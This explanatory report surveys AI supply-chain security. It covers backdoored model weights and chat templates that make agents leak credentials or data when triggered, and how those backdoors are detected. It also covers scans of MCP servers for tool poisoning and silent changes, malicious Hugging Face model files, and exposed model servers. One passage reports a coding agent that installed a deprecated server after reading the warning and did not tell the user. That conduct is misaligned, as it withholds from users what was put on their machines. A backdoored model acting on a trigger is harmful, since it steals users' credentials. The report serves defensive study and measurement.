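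### Comparing the experiments

| Study | What the researchers altered | Access an attacker needs | Model size (parameters) | Result with the trigger | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Weights, through fine-tuning | Ability to train and publish a model | 4 and 8 billion | Hidden command in 99.6–99.9% of requests | Command monitor, high-temperature tests and weight comparison worked; safety benchmarks failed |
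| Fogel and colleagues, chat templates | Chat template only | Ability to republish a model file | 1 to 72 billion | Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%; attacker's goal met in 19–69% of AgentDojo cases | Comparison with the original template can reveal it; hub scans missed it |
| Zhang and Pei | Weights, through fine-tuning | Ability to train and publish a model, and a server | 7 to 20 billion | Data-leaking tool calls in 94–99% of requests | Filters on search results did not stop it |
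| Fogel and colleagues, BadEngram | Built-in memory | Ability to edit and republish weights | 14.2 million and 176 billion | 96.6% in the small model; 47.8–64.0% in the large one | Signature check that included the memory |
| ProjectDiscovery | Weights | Ability to train and publish a model | 7 billion | Credentials sent in a recorded demonstration | The researchers expect almost all current tools to miss it |
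| Tanveer | A small number of weights | Ability to edit and republish weights | 124 million to 31.3 billion | Exact planted output in 8 of 18 models at first settings | Scanner identified 4 of 5 altered models but cleared no clean ones |

The results can't be ranked against each other because the researchers counted different things as success. Some counted a stolen credential, others a harmful answer or a single planted word. The researchers also chose the triggers and made sure they appeared, whereas a company's risk depends on how often its own work would set off the backdoor. A rare trigger phrase might never come up, but a date trigger would affect every request from that day on.

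Most of the weight experiments used models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The backdoor in the 176-billion-parameter model fired less reliably than most of those in smaller models. That experiment also used a different method and tried to produce a different behaviour, so the result doesn't show that large models resist backdoors.

### Searching for an unknown backdoor

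For most of these detectors, the researchers knew what they had planted, an advantage that a company would lack. Tanveer built a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor the planted output. It tries rare words and special symbols from the model's vocabulary and checks the answers for signs of a dangerous tool call, without running any tool calls.

The scanner examined 22 models, of which 5 had backdoors. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A company that rejected every flagged model would therefore reject all 22. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules using models from the same collection, so it might do worse on new ones.

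Comparing a model's weights with a trusted original had a similar problem. It flagged two altered models, but also one that had only had harmless fine-tuning, so Pallakonda and colleagues needed a control model trained with the same recipe.

Tanveer also tried to expose backdoors by sampling many answers under varied settings, a method similar to the high-temperature test. This exposed the planted phrase in 31 of 39 answers from a model trained on poisoned data, but exposed nothing in 39 answers from a model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly. With only one model of each kind, the results can't establish a general rule, but they show that a test that detects one backdoor can miss another.

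A better trial would have one group plant backdoors and another look for them. The searchers would receive a mix of clean and altered models without knowing the triggers, the hidden behaviour or how many models had been altered. Pallakonda and colleagues, both Fogel studies and Tanveer did not test their detectors this way. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes research into the properties of language model backdoors as groundwork for a practical scanner. Such a scanner's usefulness to a company will depend on how well it finds backdoors its makers did not build and how many clean models it flags.

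### From a written tool call to an action

A backdoored model can mislead the person who reads its answers, and if it has tools, it can also act before anyone reads its output. Tanveer distinguishes between a model writing a tool call and a system carrying it out, since the software around the model may reject the call.

The experiments stop at different points along this path. Tanveer measured only whether the planted text appeared. Pallakonda and colleagues counted the upload commands their models wrote, but the storage location in the command didn't exist, so no data could reach it. Zhang and Pei ran the tool calls in an isolated environment with invented user data.

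Fogel and colleagues gave a browser agent a model with an altered chat template and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without the trigger, the server received nothing. The trials were few, but they show that an ordinary agent can carry out the hidden call.

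At the example company, a backdoored model would recreate the confused-deputy problem, because the MCP servers would attach the programmers' valid tokens to its calls. But the harmful instruction would already be inside the model, so nobody would have to send one.

A model that resists prompt injection can still have a backdoor. An injected instruction has to overcome the model's training, but a backdoor is either part of that training or delivered through the chat template as a trusted instruction. A company's copy could ignore hundreds of poisoned tool descriptions in testing and still steal credentials when the trigger appears.

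The company can still stop the action after the model has requested it. It can monitor commands, limit the agent's permissions or ask a person to approve each call. Human approval may become less reliable over time, though. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who check every call at first and switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right often enough. This makes a backdoor with a later trigger date harder to stop, because the agent may have worked well for months by then and users may no longer be checking its calls.

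These measures might not stop Mada's altered models, which hide the flaw in the code the programmer asked for. A command monitor might show only a normal file edit, and the company would depend on code review to find the flaw before anyone runs the program.

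## What scans of MCP servers have found

Researchers estimate how often a company would encounter a dangerous MCP server in practice by examining servers that people have published or put online. Most either read source code or send requests to running servers, and each method misses servers that the other can reach.

A code scanner searches a server's source code for signs of known weaknesses, such as a line that turns off the login. One researcher can check thousands of servers this way, including local ones that no outsider could contact. However, the scanner needs published code, and it can't detect how an operator has set up a running copy. For example, the operator may have put a login in front of a server whose code has none.

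A probe connects to a running server without credentials, requests its list of tools, and may send test requests. This can show how the server behaves in deployment. But a probe can't reach local servers, and it reveals little about remote servers that require authentication.

### The registry census

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 and published the results in September. The registry listed 21,643 servers, but Kraishan could scan only 14,353 (66.3%) because the rest gave no usable GitHub address for their code or pointed to repositories that no longer existed. The scanner checked up to 40 files from each repository against 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness.

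Text patterns raise false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample of 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes in which the scanner had found anything. Kraishan counted a finding as a false alarm if the code left it unclear. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, to look for weaknesses it had missed. That brought the total to 414 hand labels.

| Class | What the scanner looks for | Servers flagged | Findings confirmed by hand | Corrected share of servers |
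|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | A server open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Libraries with no fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | Fetching any web address a request supplies | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | Text from a request reaching a system command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | Permissions much wider than the task needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
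| Insecure secrets | Passwords or keys handled unsafely | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | Forwarding the caller's token to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | Nothing to check | None |

The last column corrects for false alarms. For unauthenticated exposure, the scanner flagged 1,373 of the 14,353 servers, or 9.57%. Kraishan confirmed 30 of the 42 findings checked in that class, or 71%. Multiplying 9.57% by 30/42 gives 6.83%, or about 980 servers. Because 42 is a small sample, the true figure could plausibly be between 5.4% and 7.9%.

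Most of these findings come from three practices: accepting connections from any network address instead of only from the same machine, explicitly switching off authentication, and letting scripts from any website call the server. Kraishan blames the templates and frameworks that developers start from, where these settings are the easiest to use.

The scanner flagged 11.14% of servers for weaknesses in any class that Kraishan rates as highly severe, and the correction reduces this to about 7.6%. A company that picked a server at random from the registry would therefore have roughly a 1-in-13 chance of getting one with a serious weakness that the scanner can detect. The weakness might still be harmless in practice, since the scan can't show whether an attacker could reach the affected code.

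The corrected figures could also be too low. Two of the 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing contained a real weakness, in both cases token passthrough. Kraishan calls this miss rate small, but the scanner found nothing in more than 240,000 files. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of those files would contain a weakness the scanner missed, close to the 4,719 findings it reported. An estimate from two cases is very rough, but token passthrough may be much more common than 0.54%.

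Many people choose a server by its stars, which GitHub users give to projects to show approval. In the census, stars had almost no relation to the number of findings. The scanner reported a high-severity weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, but the rate showed no clear trend in between. Popular servers tend to have more code, which gives the scanner more to flag. Among servers of similar size and age, the popular ones did somewhat better.

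### How false alarms distort other scans

Raw counts of command injection can be misleading because the pattern matches code that runs a system command, whether or not an outsider controls any part of that command. Kraishan rejected 35 of the 42 findings checked, so probably only about 25 of the 152 flagged servers have a real flaw.

Other scanners have similar trouble. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe a scan of more than 19,000 server repositories by the security company Trend Micro, in which only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities identified by AI proved exploitable.

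*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several scanners on the same 100 servers. The researchers counted a finding as correct only if they could reproduce the harmful effect on an isolated machine. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, had 27 correct findings out of 141 (19%), and AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, had 70 out of 191 (37%). The researchers' own scanner, SCAN-MCP, had 124 out of 150 (83%). Because they also judged the results, an independent comparison might be less favourable to SCAN-MCP.

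SCAN-MCP owes some of its accuracy to filters that discard doubtful findings. With the filters off, it produced 519 reports, of which 168 described real flaws. The filters removed 325 false alarms and 44 real flaws. A company with few security staff might accept missing those 44 flaws, but one about to connect a server to its payroll system might prefer to read the extra reports.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers collected in 2025. Taking 83% of that total, or over 22,000, may not give an accurate count of real flaws, because the 100 servers in the sample averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, and so may not be typical. Several reports can also describe the same defect. Zha and colleagues warn that their total doesn't measure how common vulnerabilities are.

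The more useful result concerns flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools together. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can put a forbidden command in a file and then ask the first tool to run the file. A reviewer who checked each tool separately could approve both.

SCAN-MCP reported 20 such combinations in the sample. The researchers confirmed 19 of them, in 9 of the 100 servers. None of the 19 attacks worked when they tried the final tool alone. The other scanners in the comparison mostly examine one tool at a time. SCAN-MCP looks only for combinations within a single server, but an agent may combine tools from several.

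Public vulnerability records contain far fewer cases than the scans do. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 entries, 35 of them about open-source MCP servers. These entries are firmer evidence than a scanner's flags, but the count is a minimum because a flaw enters the database only after someone finds and reports it.

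### Searching for poisoned tool descriptions

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. The accuracy measurements exclude tool poisoning because there were no findings to check, so nobody knows how well the scanner's four patterns detect it. The patterns look for explicit instructions to the model, such as an order to hide an action from the user or to read a credentials file first. An attacker could evade them by wording an instruction differently or by having the server fetch its tool descriptions from elsewhere when it runs.

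Kraishan calculates from the zero result that at most 0.027% of servers, or about four, contain this kind of poisoning. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner looks for poisoning in the tool descriptions it extracts from the code, and it extracted descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Applying the same formula to those repositories alone gives a limit of about 0.09%. Even so, obvious tool poisoning appears to be very rare in the official registry.

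An earlier study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seems to say otherwise. It evaluated 1,899 open-source servers and reports that 5.5% exhibit tool poisoning. But the researchers tested only 73 servers for tool poisoning, so the figure doesn't mean that they found about 100 poisoned servers. They first dropped projects with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, which left 583. Because the scanner for tool poisoning took a lot of work to set up, they drew a random sample of 83 from those, and they could not get it to run on ten of them.

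The 5.5% therefore corresponds to four servers. Even if all four findings were correct, the sample is so small that the true rate among the 583 could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The researchers call the findings potential tool poisoning and don't report checking whether the descriptions were malicious.

The two studies also differ in timing and method, which could affect the result. Hasan and colleagues collected their servers in March 2025, before the official registry existed, and used a scanner that connects to a running server and reads the descriptions it sends. Kraishan searched source code for a short list of phrases. The scanner may have flagged harmless descriptions that were worded as commands, and Kraishan's search may have missed real attacks. The published results don't establish which happened, but checking the four flagged servers by hand would show whether they were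 false alarms.

Hasan and colleagues' 7.2% figure for ordinary vulnerabilities is based on better coverage, because they scanned all 583 servers for them. Exposed credentials were the most common problem, found in 3.6% of servers, and included keys in valid formats for OpenAI, Google and GitHub accounts. The vulnerability scanner found no problems in servers maintained by the companies whose products they connect to. While setting up servers by hand, the researchers also noticed one that needed access to the whole disk and another that approved sensitive operations automatically. The tool-poisoning scanner had flagged neither, because it reads only tool descriptions.

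More often, tool descriptions are missing information. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports on 195 randomly chosen servers that the researchers were able to run. All 2,766 of their tools had validly structured definitions, but 122 of the 194 servers with any tools left out the optional labels that indicate whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Without those labels, a host can't use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. The server's author also writes the labels, so a malicious author could label a destructive tool as harmless.

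### Servers that change after publication

The registry records each version a publisher submits, so Kraishan could compare versions of the same server. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertise. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the names and identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
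|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds because about nine in ten of those servers had a changed description in the registry. People read that description when they browse the catalogue, and it is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. Even correcting a spelling mistake there counts as a silent change.

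The 4.2% matters more for security. These 370 servers kept their name while their remote service's address moved to another host, so a user who connects by that name now sends requests, and perhaps a token, to a different machine. A rug pull might look like this from outside, but the same thing happens when a company changes its cloud provider or buys a better web address. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine.

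A routine move and a takeover produce the same record in the registry. To distinguish them, someone would have to find out who controls the new host and whether the publisher meant to move there. The effect on existing users also depends on their client. A client that saved the old address at installation will keep using it, while one that looks up the name again will switch to the new address.

Half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day they were first published. Many of those publishers were probably fixing a new entry, but any review of the first version was still out of date by the end of that day.

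Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The data can't show that one causes the other, and Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless development. A company might use the link to decide which servers to review first, although this would select two in five servers with several versions.

None of these figures cover changes to tool definitions, which matter most for tool poisoning. The registry's 72,606 version records contain no tool definitions because the format has no place for them. A server's author can rewrite every tool description, or make a tool that reads files start deleting them, and the registry entry will look the same. The 51.1% is therefore not the share of servers whose tools changed. To find out whether a server's tools have changed, a company has to compare the server's tool lists itself.

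### Servers that answer strangers

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports on a July 2026 search for MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including package sites, MCP directories and search engines for internet-connected machines. Over four rounds, 640 addresses responded as working MCP servers, and Padilla's software ran security tests on 414 of them.

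After manual checks, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. One server let a search request alter the underlying database query so that it returned far more than it should. Another would fetch any web address it received, including the internal one where cloud machines get their credentials. Padilla inferred this second flaw from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, and did not retrieve any credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the internal address, but it is weak evidence that an attacker would have obtained anything. When the study appeared, 19 of the 68 reports were public, and the rest were still confidential to give maintainers time to fix the flaws.

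The automatic tests flagged many more problems than these 68. They flagged 38 servers for command injection and 47 for tool poisoning, which would be 11% of those audited. Padilla has not yet measured how often the tests are right, so these counts should be read with the same caution as those from an uncorrected code scan.

One test looked for rug pulls by requesting a server's tool list, then requesting it again about 30 seconds later or after calling a tool. A server that waits a week before changing its tool list would pass. The malicious server in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, which changed after its second use, might also have passed.

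Padilla also counted 687 tools across the 640 servers that appeared to run system commands without a login. The software identified them largely by names and descriptions such as "run_command". One server can offer many such tools, and some may run in a sandbox, so the count doesn't measure how many machines a stranger could take over.

Of the 414 audited servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Many of these used a fixed token or an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request, so it is an overstatement to call them all unauthenticated, as Padilla sometimes does. These methods are weaker than a proper OAuth login, and some of the tokens were empty or easy to guess, but others may have blocked unauthorized access. In the one round where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential, there were 106 out of 464 (23%).

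The way Padilla chose servers also pushes the 91.8% up. A server that requires a login before responding would not have completed the first exchange of messages, so it would not have counted as confirmed. Others dropped out because they rejected the later tests. The result therefore describes only servers that responded without a login, and few of those are likely to have strict login requirements.

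The 91.8% doesn't contradict the 9.57% from the registry census. The census included thousands of local servers, which don't need OAuth. It also searched for specific lines of code that open a server to the network or weaken its protection, whereas Padilla recorded whether a running server used OAuth.

The volunteer's email server at the example company has no OAuth, but it runs on a programmer's laptop and takes messages only from the coding agent. Nothing about this setup would cause the census to flag it, and Padilla could not have found it. If a programmer put the same server on a public address to use it from home, Padilla could find it and count it among the servers without OAuth. The census might still not flag it, because its code might not contain the lines the scanner looks for.

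Many MCP servers stay on the internet only briefly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this mostly to temporary test systems and developers' experiments. Of the 41 servers rated most dangerous, only 9 (22%) had stopped responding, perhaps because people were using them for real work.

The 640 are also a small share of the roughly 21,000 public MCP addresses that Censys, an internet-scanning company, counted in May 2026. Padilla warns that the servers left out of the audit may differ from the 414 in it, so the results can't reliably be extrapolated to all 21,000.

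### Abandoned servers that agents still install

Scans of published servers give every server equal weight, however many people use it. Glow Labs, a security company's research group, instead studied what coding agents install. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, November 2026) reported the findings, which Glow Labs calls MCPhantom.

The group read records of real coding sessions and found that agents had installed abandoned servers. In one case, a developer asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic that, according to its repository, will receive no more security updates. The agent probably chose it because the model had learned the old package's name during training. Agents from several companies, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, made the same choice.

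Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an abandoned server had been installed or suggested. According to the report, the agent appears to have supplied the old name itself in 98% of these sessions, while the user asked for it in the other 2%. Because other sessions were excluded, the figures can't show how often agents install or suggest abandoned servers.

The abandoned packages have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. As with MCP's other download figures, automated systems may account for many of these downloads, but five of the packages are still among the 100 most downloaded MCP packages on npm. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make this server run any command on the machine. The maintainers, who had archived the server in May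 2025, replied that they would not fix the vulnerability. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use any of the four.

A company might not notice that it has such a server. The agent starts it with npx, so it doesn't appear in the project's list of libraries, where many security tools look. The flaws also have no entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, so a tool that checks packages against it would miss them. npm can mark a package as deprecated, but npx will still install it. Zorz reports that in one session the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

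### What scans cannot see

The largest gap in the scans is the servers that companies build for themselves, which may connect an agent to payroll, customer records or a factory's control system. Their code sits in private repositories and they run on internal networks, so scans of the registry and the internet miss them. These servers may be safer than public ones, because a security team reviewed them and only employees can reach them, or less safe, because developers wrote them in a hurry and relied on the internal network to keep attackers out, and public scans can't show which is more common.

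Outsiders can examine commercial remote servers only in part. The example company's ticket-system vendor can keep its source code secret, which rules out a code scan, and refuse connections without a login, which rules out most probes. The company would have to ask for the vendor's test results or arrange an inspection by contract.

Public scans also cover many servers that companies may never use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which examined 8,401 projects from six marketplaces, classes more than half of projects as low-value or abandoned. In Kraishan's census, about half of the scanned servers had no stars. A weakness in 6.83% of registry servers could therefore affect a much larger or smaller share of the servers that companies run. To estimate that share, researchers would need to know which servers companies have installed, and with what permissions.

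A scan can find a weakness in a server but not whether anyone has exploited it. Neither the registry census nor Padilla's probe looked for signs of past attacks, so their figures can't show how often attackers exploit MCP servers. That evidence has to come from server operators' logs and investigations.

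## What scans of model hubs and exposed model servers have found

Most people who publish pickle files are only storing a model, so counting malicious files requires a stricter test than the file format. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026) uses the results of an automatic scanner. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026), Ali and Case ran the models and recorded whether they did anything harmful.

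| Test | Models that met it | Models examined |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a pickle file | 44.9% | Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 |
| A scanner has flagged it | 16,977 | Hugging Face models in a security company's database, January 2026 |
| Does something harmful when run | 41 | 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, March to May 2026 |
| The researchers call it real malware | 2 | The same 105,000 |

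The first three rows cover different sets of models, so dividing one by another would not give a meaningful rate.

### Models that a scanner flagged

The October study took its list from Insights DB, where the security company Protect AI records the results of its Hugging Face scans. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so the 16,977 flagged ones are less than 1% of the total.

Insights DB may flag a model because a file contains code that runs on loading, because the model includes unsafe operations that run when someone uses it, or because its structure has been altered to manipulate its answers. The researchers did not check each file by hand, so some of the 16,977 are probably harmless. They acknowledge that their results depend on the reliability of the automatic labels.

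The researchers then searched public code and Hugging Face's own records for the names of the flagged models.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Published software packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly ready-to-run containers |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 | 419 derived models |
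| Spaces, the web applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The most frequently named model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Next is a model for classifying the sentiment of text, which has over 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces. The study repeats the scanner's verdict that this second model is malicious but doesn't describe any harmful behavior.

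A program that mentions a model in its code may not load it, because the line may never run or the program may send its requests to a copy hosted elsewhere. To get closer to actual use, the researchers examined 1,156 Python files, excluding test code. They found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported weakness. In 272 of these, the loading function had no protection against malicious files, and in another 261 the developer had turned the protection off or not asked for it.

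The figure of 261 may overstate the danger. Recent versions of PyTorch use the restricted loader by default, so a program that doesn't mention the setting may still be protected. The study did not run the programs, so it can't show how many were protected.

None of the common code patterns checked who had made the model or whether anyone had changed it. Some programs checked a condition before loading the model, but it was a practical one, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. The researchers' method picks out the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers.

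### How flagged models spread

Fine-tuning doesn't normally copy a malicious pickle payload into the new model, because the software loads the old file, adjusts the weights and writes a new file. But whoever fine-tunes the model has to load the original file, which can run the attacker's code on the machine they use. The number of derived models, 419, is therefore better evidence of how many people may have loaded a flagged file than of how many more files are infected. Scanners had flagged 43 of the 419.

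The risky format tends to persist. Only four of the sentiment model's 24 derived models have moved to safetensors. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so the absence of a warning on their pages is weak evidence that they are safe.

A company may use a flagged model without knowing it, because a container can include code that fetches the model, and an engineer who installs the container never visits the model's page, where the warning appears. The study probably undercounts this kind of use, since it could not search private code or detect model names that a program assembles as it runs.

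### Watching what a model does

Ali and Case built a system called ModelShield, which runs each model on an isolated machine and judges it by its actions.

1. It identifies the file format and prepares a made-up input, such as a random image or a string of words.
2. It loads the model in a separate process with limits on memory and time, then usually gives it the input.
3. A monitor inside the operating system records requests to open a file, start a program or connect to another machine.
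4. The system links each request to the loading or use of the model, including requests from any program the model has started. This separates the model's actions from the normal activity of the software around it.
5. It compares the sequence of actions with 195 patterns of known attacks.

A single suspicious action is usually not enough to flag a model. One pattern, for example, requires the model to read a private key, connect to an outside address and then send data there. Ordinary software often reads system files or connects to the internet, so flagging each action separately would raise many false alarms.

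The researchers scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 harmful ones among the 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,560, and none among the 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle. An earlier scan of Hugging Face, which Ali and Case summarise, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. The earlier rate was lower, but those researchers analysed suspicious code without running the models, so the difference doesn't show that attacks have increased.

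Most of the 41 look like the work of security researchers. Thirty-five have names that refer to an attack, a security test or a way past a scanner, and four accounts uploaded 22 of them. Thirty-five had no downloads when ModelShield found them. One of the 41 only runs a standard command that normally creates an empty file. This shows that the model file can execute commands, but loading it would not harm a company.

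### The four malware samples

Ali and Case classify two of the 41 as real malware. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found two more samples.

| What the model pretended to be | What it did | When ModelShield found it |
|---|---|---|
| A Qwen2 language model | Gave an outside machine a remote command line | After three days and 108 downloads |
| A small add-on from fine-tuning | Collected details of the machine, its user accounts and its environment settings, and sent them out | After three days, with no downloads |
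| A version of MiniLM, a small language model | Started a command shell on loading | Within an hour, after 126 downloads |
| A Llama language model | Searched the command history for credentials and opened a remote command line | After three hours |

The first sample was easy to recognise by its size, because the file was only about 10 kilobytes and a real model of that kind would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The second sample could have been especially damaging for the example company, because a program's environment settings often include keys, and local MCP servers are supposed to receive their keys through those settings.

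The researchers don't report any victims, and the download counts can't show whether there were any. Scanners and automatic copying services also download models, which may explain how the third sample reached 126 downloads within an hour.

Malware can also be hard to tell from a test. The first sample came from an account with "Testing" in its name, and the second had "test" in its own name. The word could be an accurate description or a way to disguise malware.

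The later scan covered 224,164 models and found 105 more harmful ones, including the third and fourth samples. Even if all four samples were real attacks, they would make up fewer than one in 50,000 scanned models. The risk is probably lower than this average for a company that picks a well-known model from its original developer, and may be higher for a company that searches for an unfamiliar copy.

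### Why the scanners disagree

Static scanners check a file against a list of dangerous functions without running it. They miss harmful functions that aren't on the list, and they can't open some file formats. They also flag harmless files, because some functions on the list have legitimate uses. For instance, two leading scanners treat a common Python function for looking up part of an object as dangerous, although many legitimate models use it.

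Ali and Case compared the tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files collected by Kellas and colleagues. Kellas and colleagues also built their own tool, PickleBall, which allows only the functions that a model's library is expected to need.

| Tool | Caught, of 84 malicious files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of the 41 from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |
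| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not reported |

ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 files, or 44%. Most of these, 23 files, ran but only did things that ModelShield doesn't count as harmful, such as printing a message. Nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, four were broken, and one had been labelled malicious by mistake. ModelShield caught five of the nine after the researchers installed the missing software. An attacker's file that needed something unusual to run could be missed in the same way.

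The last column favours ModelShield because it covers only the 41 models that ModelShield found, so it can't be used to identify harmful models that ModelShield missed. The other tools also scored low partly because many of the 41 were uploaded to demonstrate a gap in a scanner. Researchers have repeatedly got past static scanners. Hugging Face's scanner had fully flagged only six of the 41 when the researchers checked, and 29 were still available in September.

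A separate test on 10,000 hub models better reflects a security team's everyday workload. The static scanners together flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, so a team would have had to dismiss about 70 false alarms for each malicious model. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the software before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. If ModelShield misses a similar share elsewhere, the true number of malicious models among the 105,000 would be somewhat higher than 41.

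Running every model also takes longer, with a median of 12.3 seconds per model. One copy of the system can process about 4,900 models a day, so it would need more than a year to check all of Hugging Face. The system accepts files of up to 5 gigabytes, which rules out many large language model files. An attack that waits for a later date or a particular input may also stay inactive during the test.

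### Counts of exposed model servers

Other researchers search the internet for model servers that strangers can reach. In September 2026, Paganini reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that the company Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests), and that only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate, which normally refuses a request until the caller logs in.

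These two figures don't separate model servers from other AI software, such as chat pages, and it is unclear whether Mysterium has published its method. Strangers could not necessarily use the other 98%, because many web applications show everyone a login page, and some servers check for a key only when a request reaches the model.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 320,102 services running 15 kinds of AI software in April 2025. The researchers found them with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. About 172,000 were in the two categories that cover model servers. The researchers then sent requests without a login to a sample of each kind.

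| Software | Purpose | Services found | Share of sample that responded without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | 155,423 | 80.5% |
| vLLM | Runs models | 6,077 | 2.8% |
| llama.cpp | Runs models | 4,234 | 10.2% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Programming notebook | 24,531 | 14.0% |

The risk depends heavily on the software. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has no built-in login, and according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), its maintainers don't plan to add one. In the sample from Hou and colleagues, 57% of the Ollama servers responded to requests for text, and 28% to the command that deletes a model.

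Services can also far outnumber the machines they run on. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one web domain that ran on only two internet addresses. They attribute such clusters to automated hosting, though a decoy that imitates many programs might look similar. An open port is also weak evidence of a working model server. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed a server only after both the program and a model responded.

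### Why the Ollama counts differ

| Source | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| LeakIX | Servers open without a login in February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Shodan, a search engine for connected machines | Servers visible in 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |
| An academic count by Xu and colleagues | All addresses seen over 362 days | 152,137 |
| SentinelOne and Censys | All servers seen during their study | About 175,000 |

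*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites the second and third figures, and TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* gives the fourth. The two large numbers include every server that appeared at any point, even briefly. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that 36% of the servers appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Thirteen percent of 175,000 is about 23,000, which is close to Shodan's figure. A better estimate of the number of Ollama servers exposed at any one time is therefore roughly 12,000 to 23,000.

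Many of these probably belong to hobbyists, since SentinelOne notes that the servers as a whole look residential. The servers that stay online behave more like cloud services, and some of those may belong to companies. The counts would not include the example company's inference server if it can be reached only from the internal network.

If an engineer opened a model server to the internet, strangers would soon find it. Elzer and colleagues put four imitation Ollama servers online for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated programs that identified the server and listed its models, but some were attempts to run commands or install cryptocurrency-mining software.

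Adding a login helps only if the operator also changes the default password. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to several model providers and stores the keys for them. The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). All 294 would have counted as protected in a scan that checked only whether a server had a login.

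### Backdoored weights

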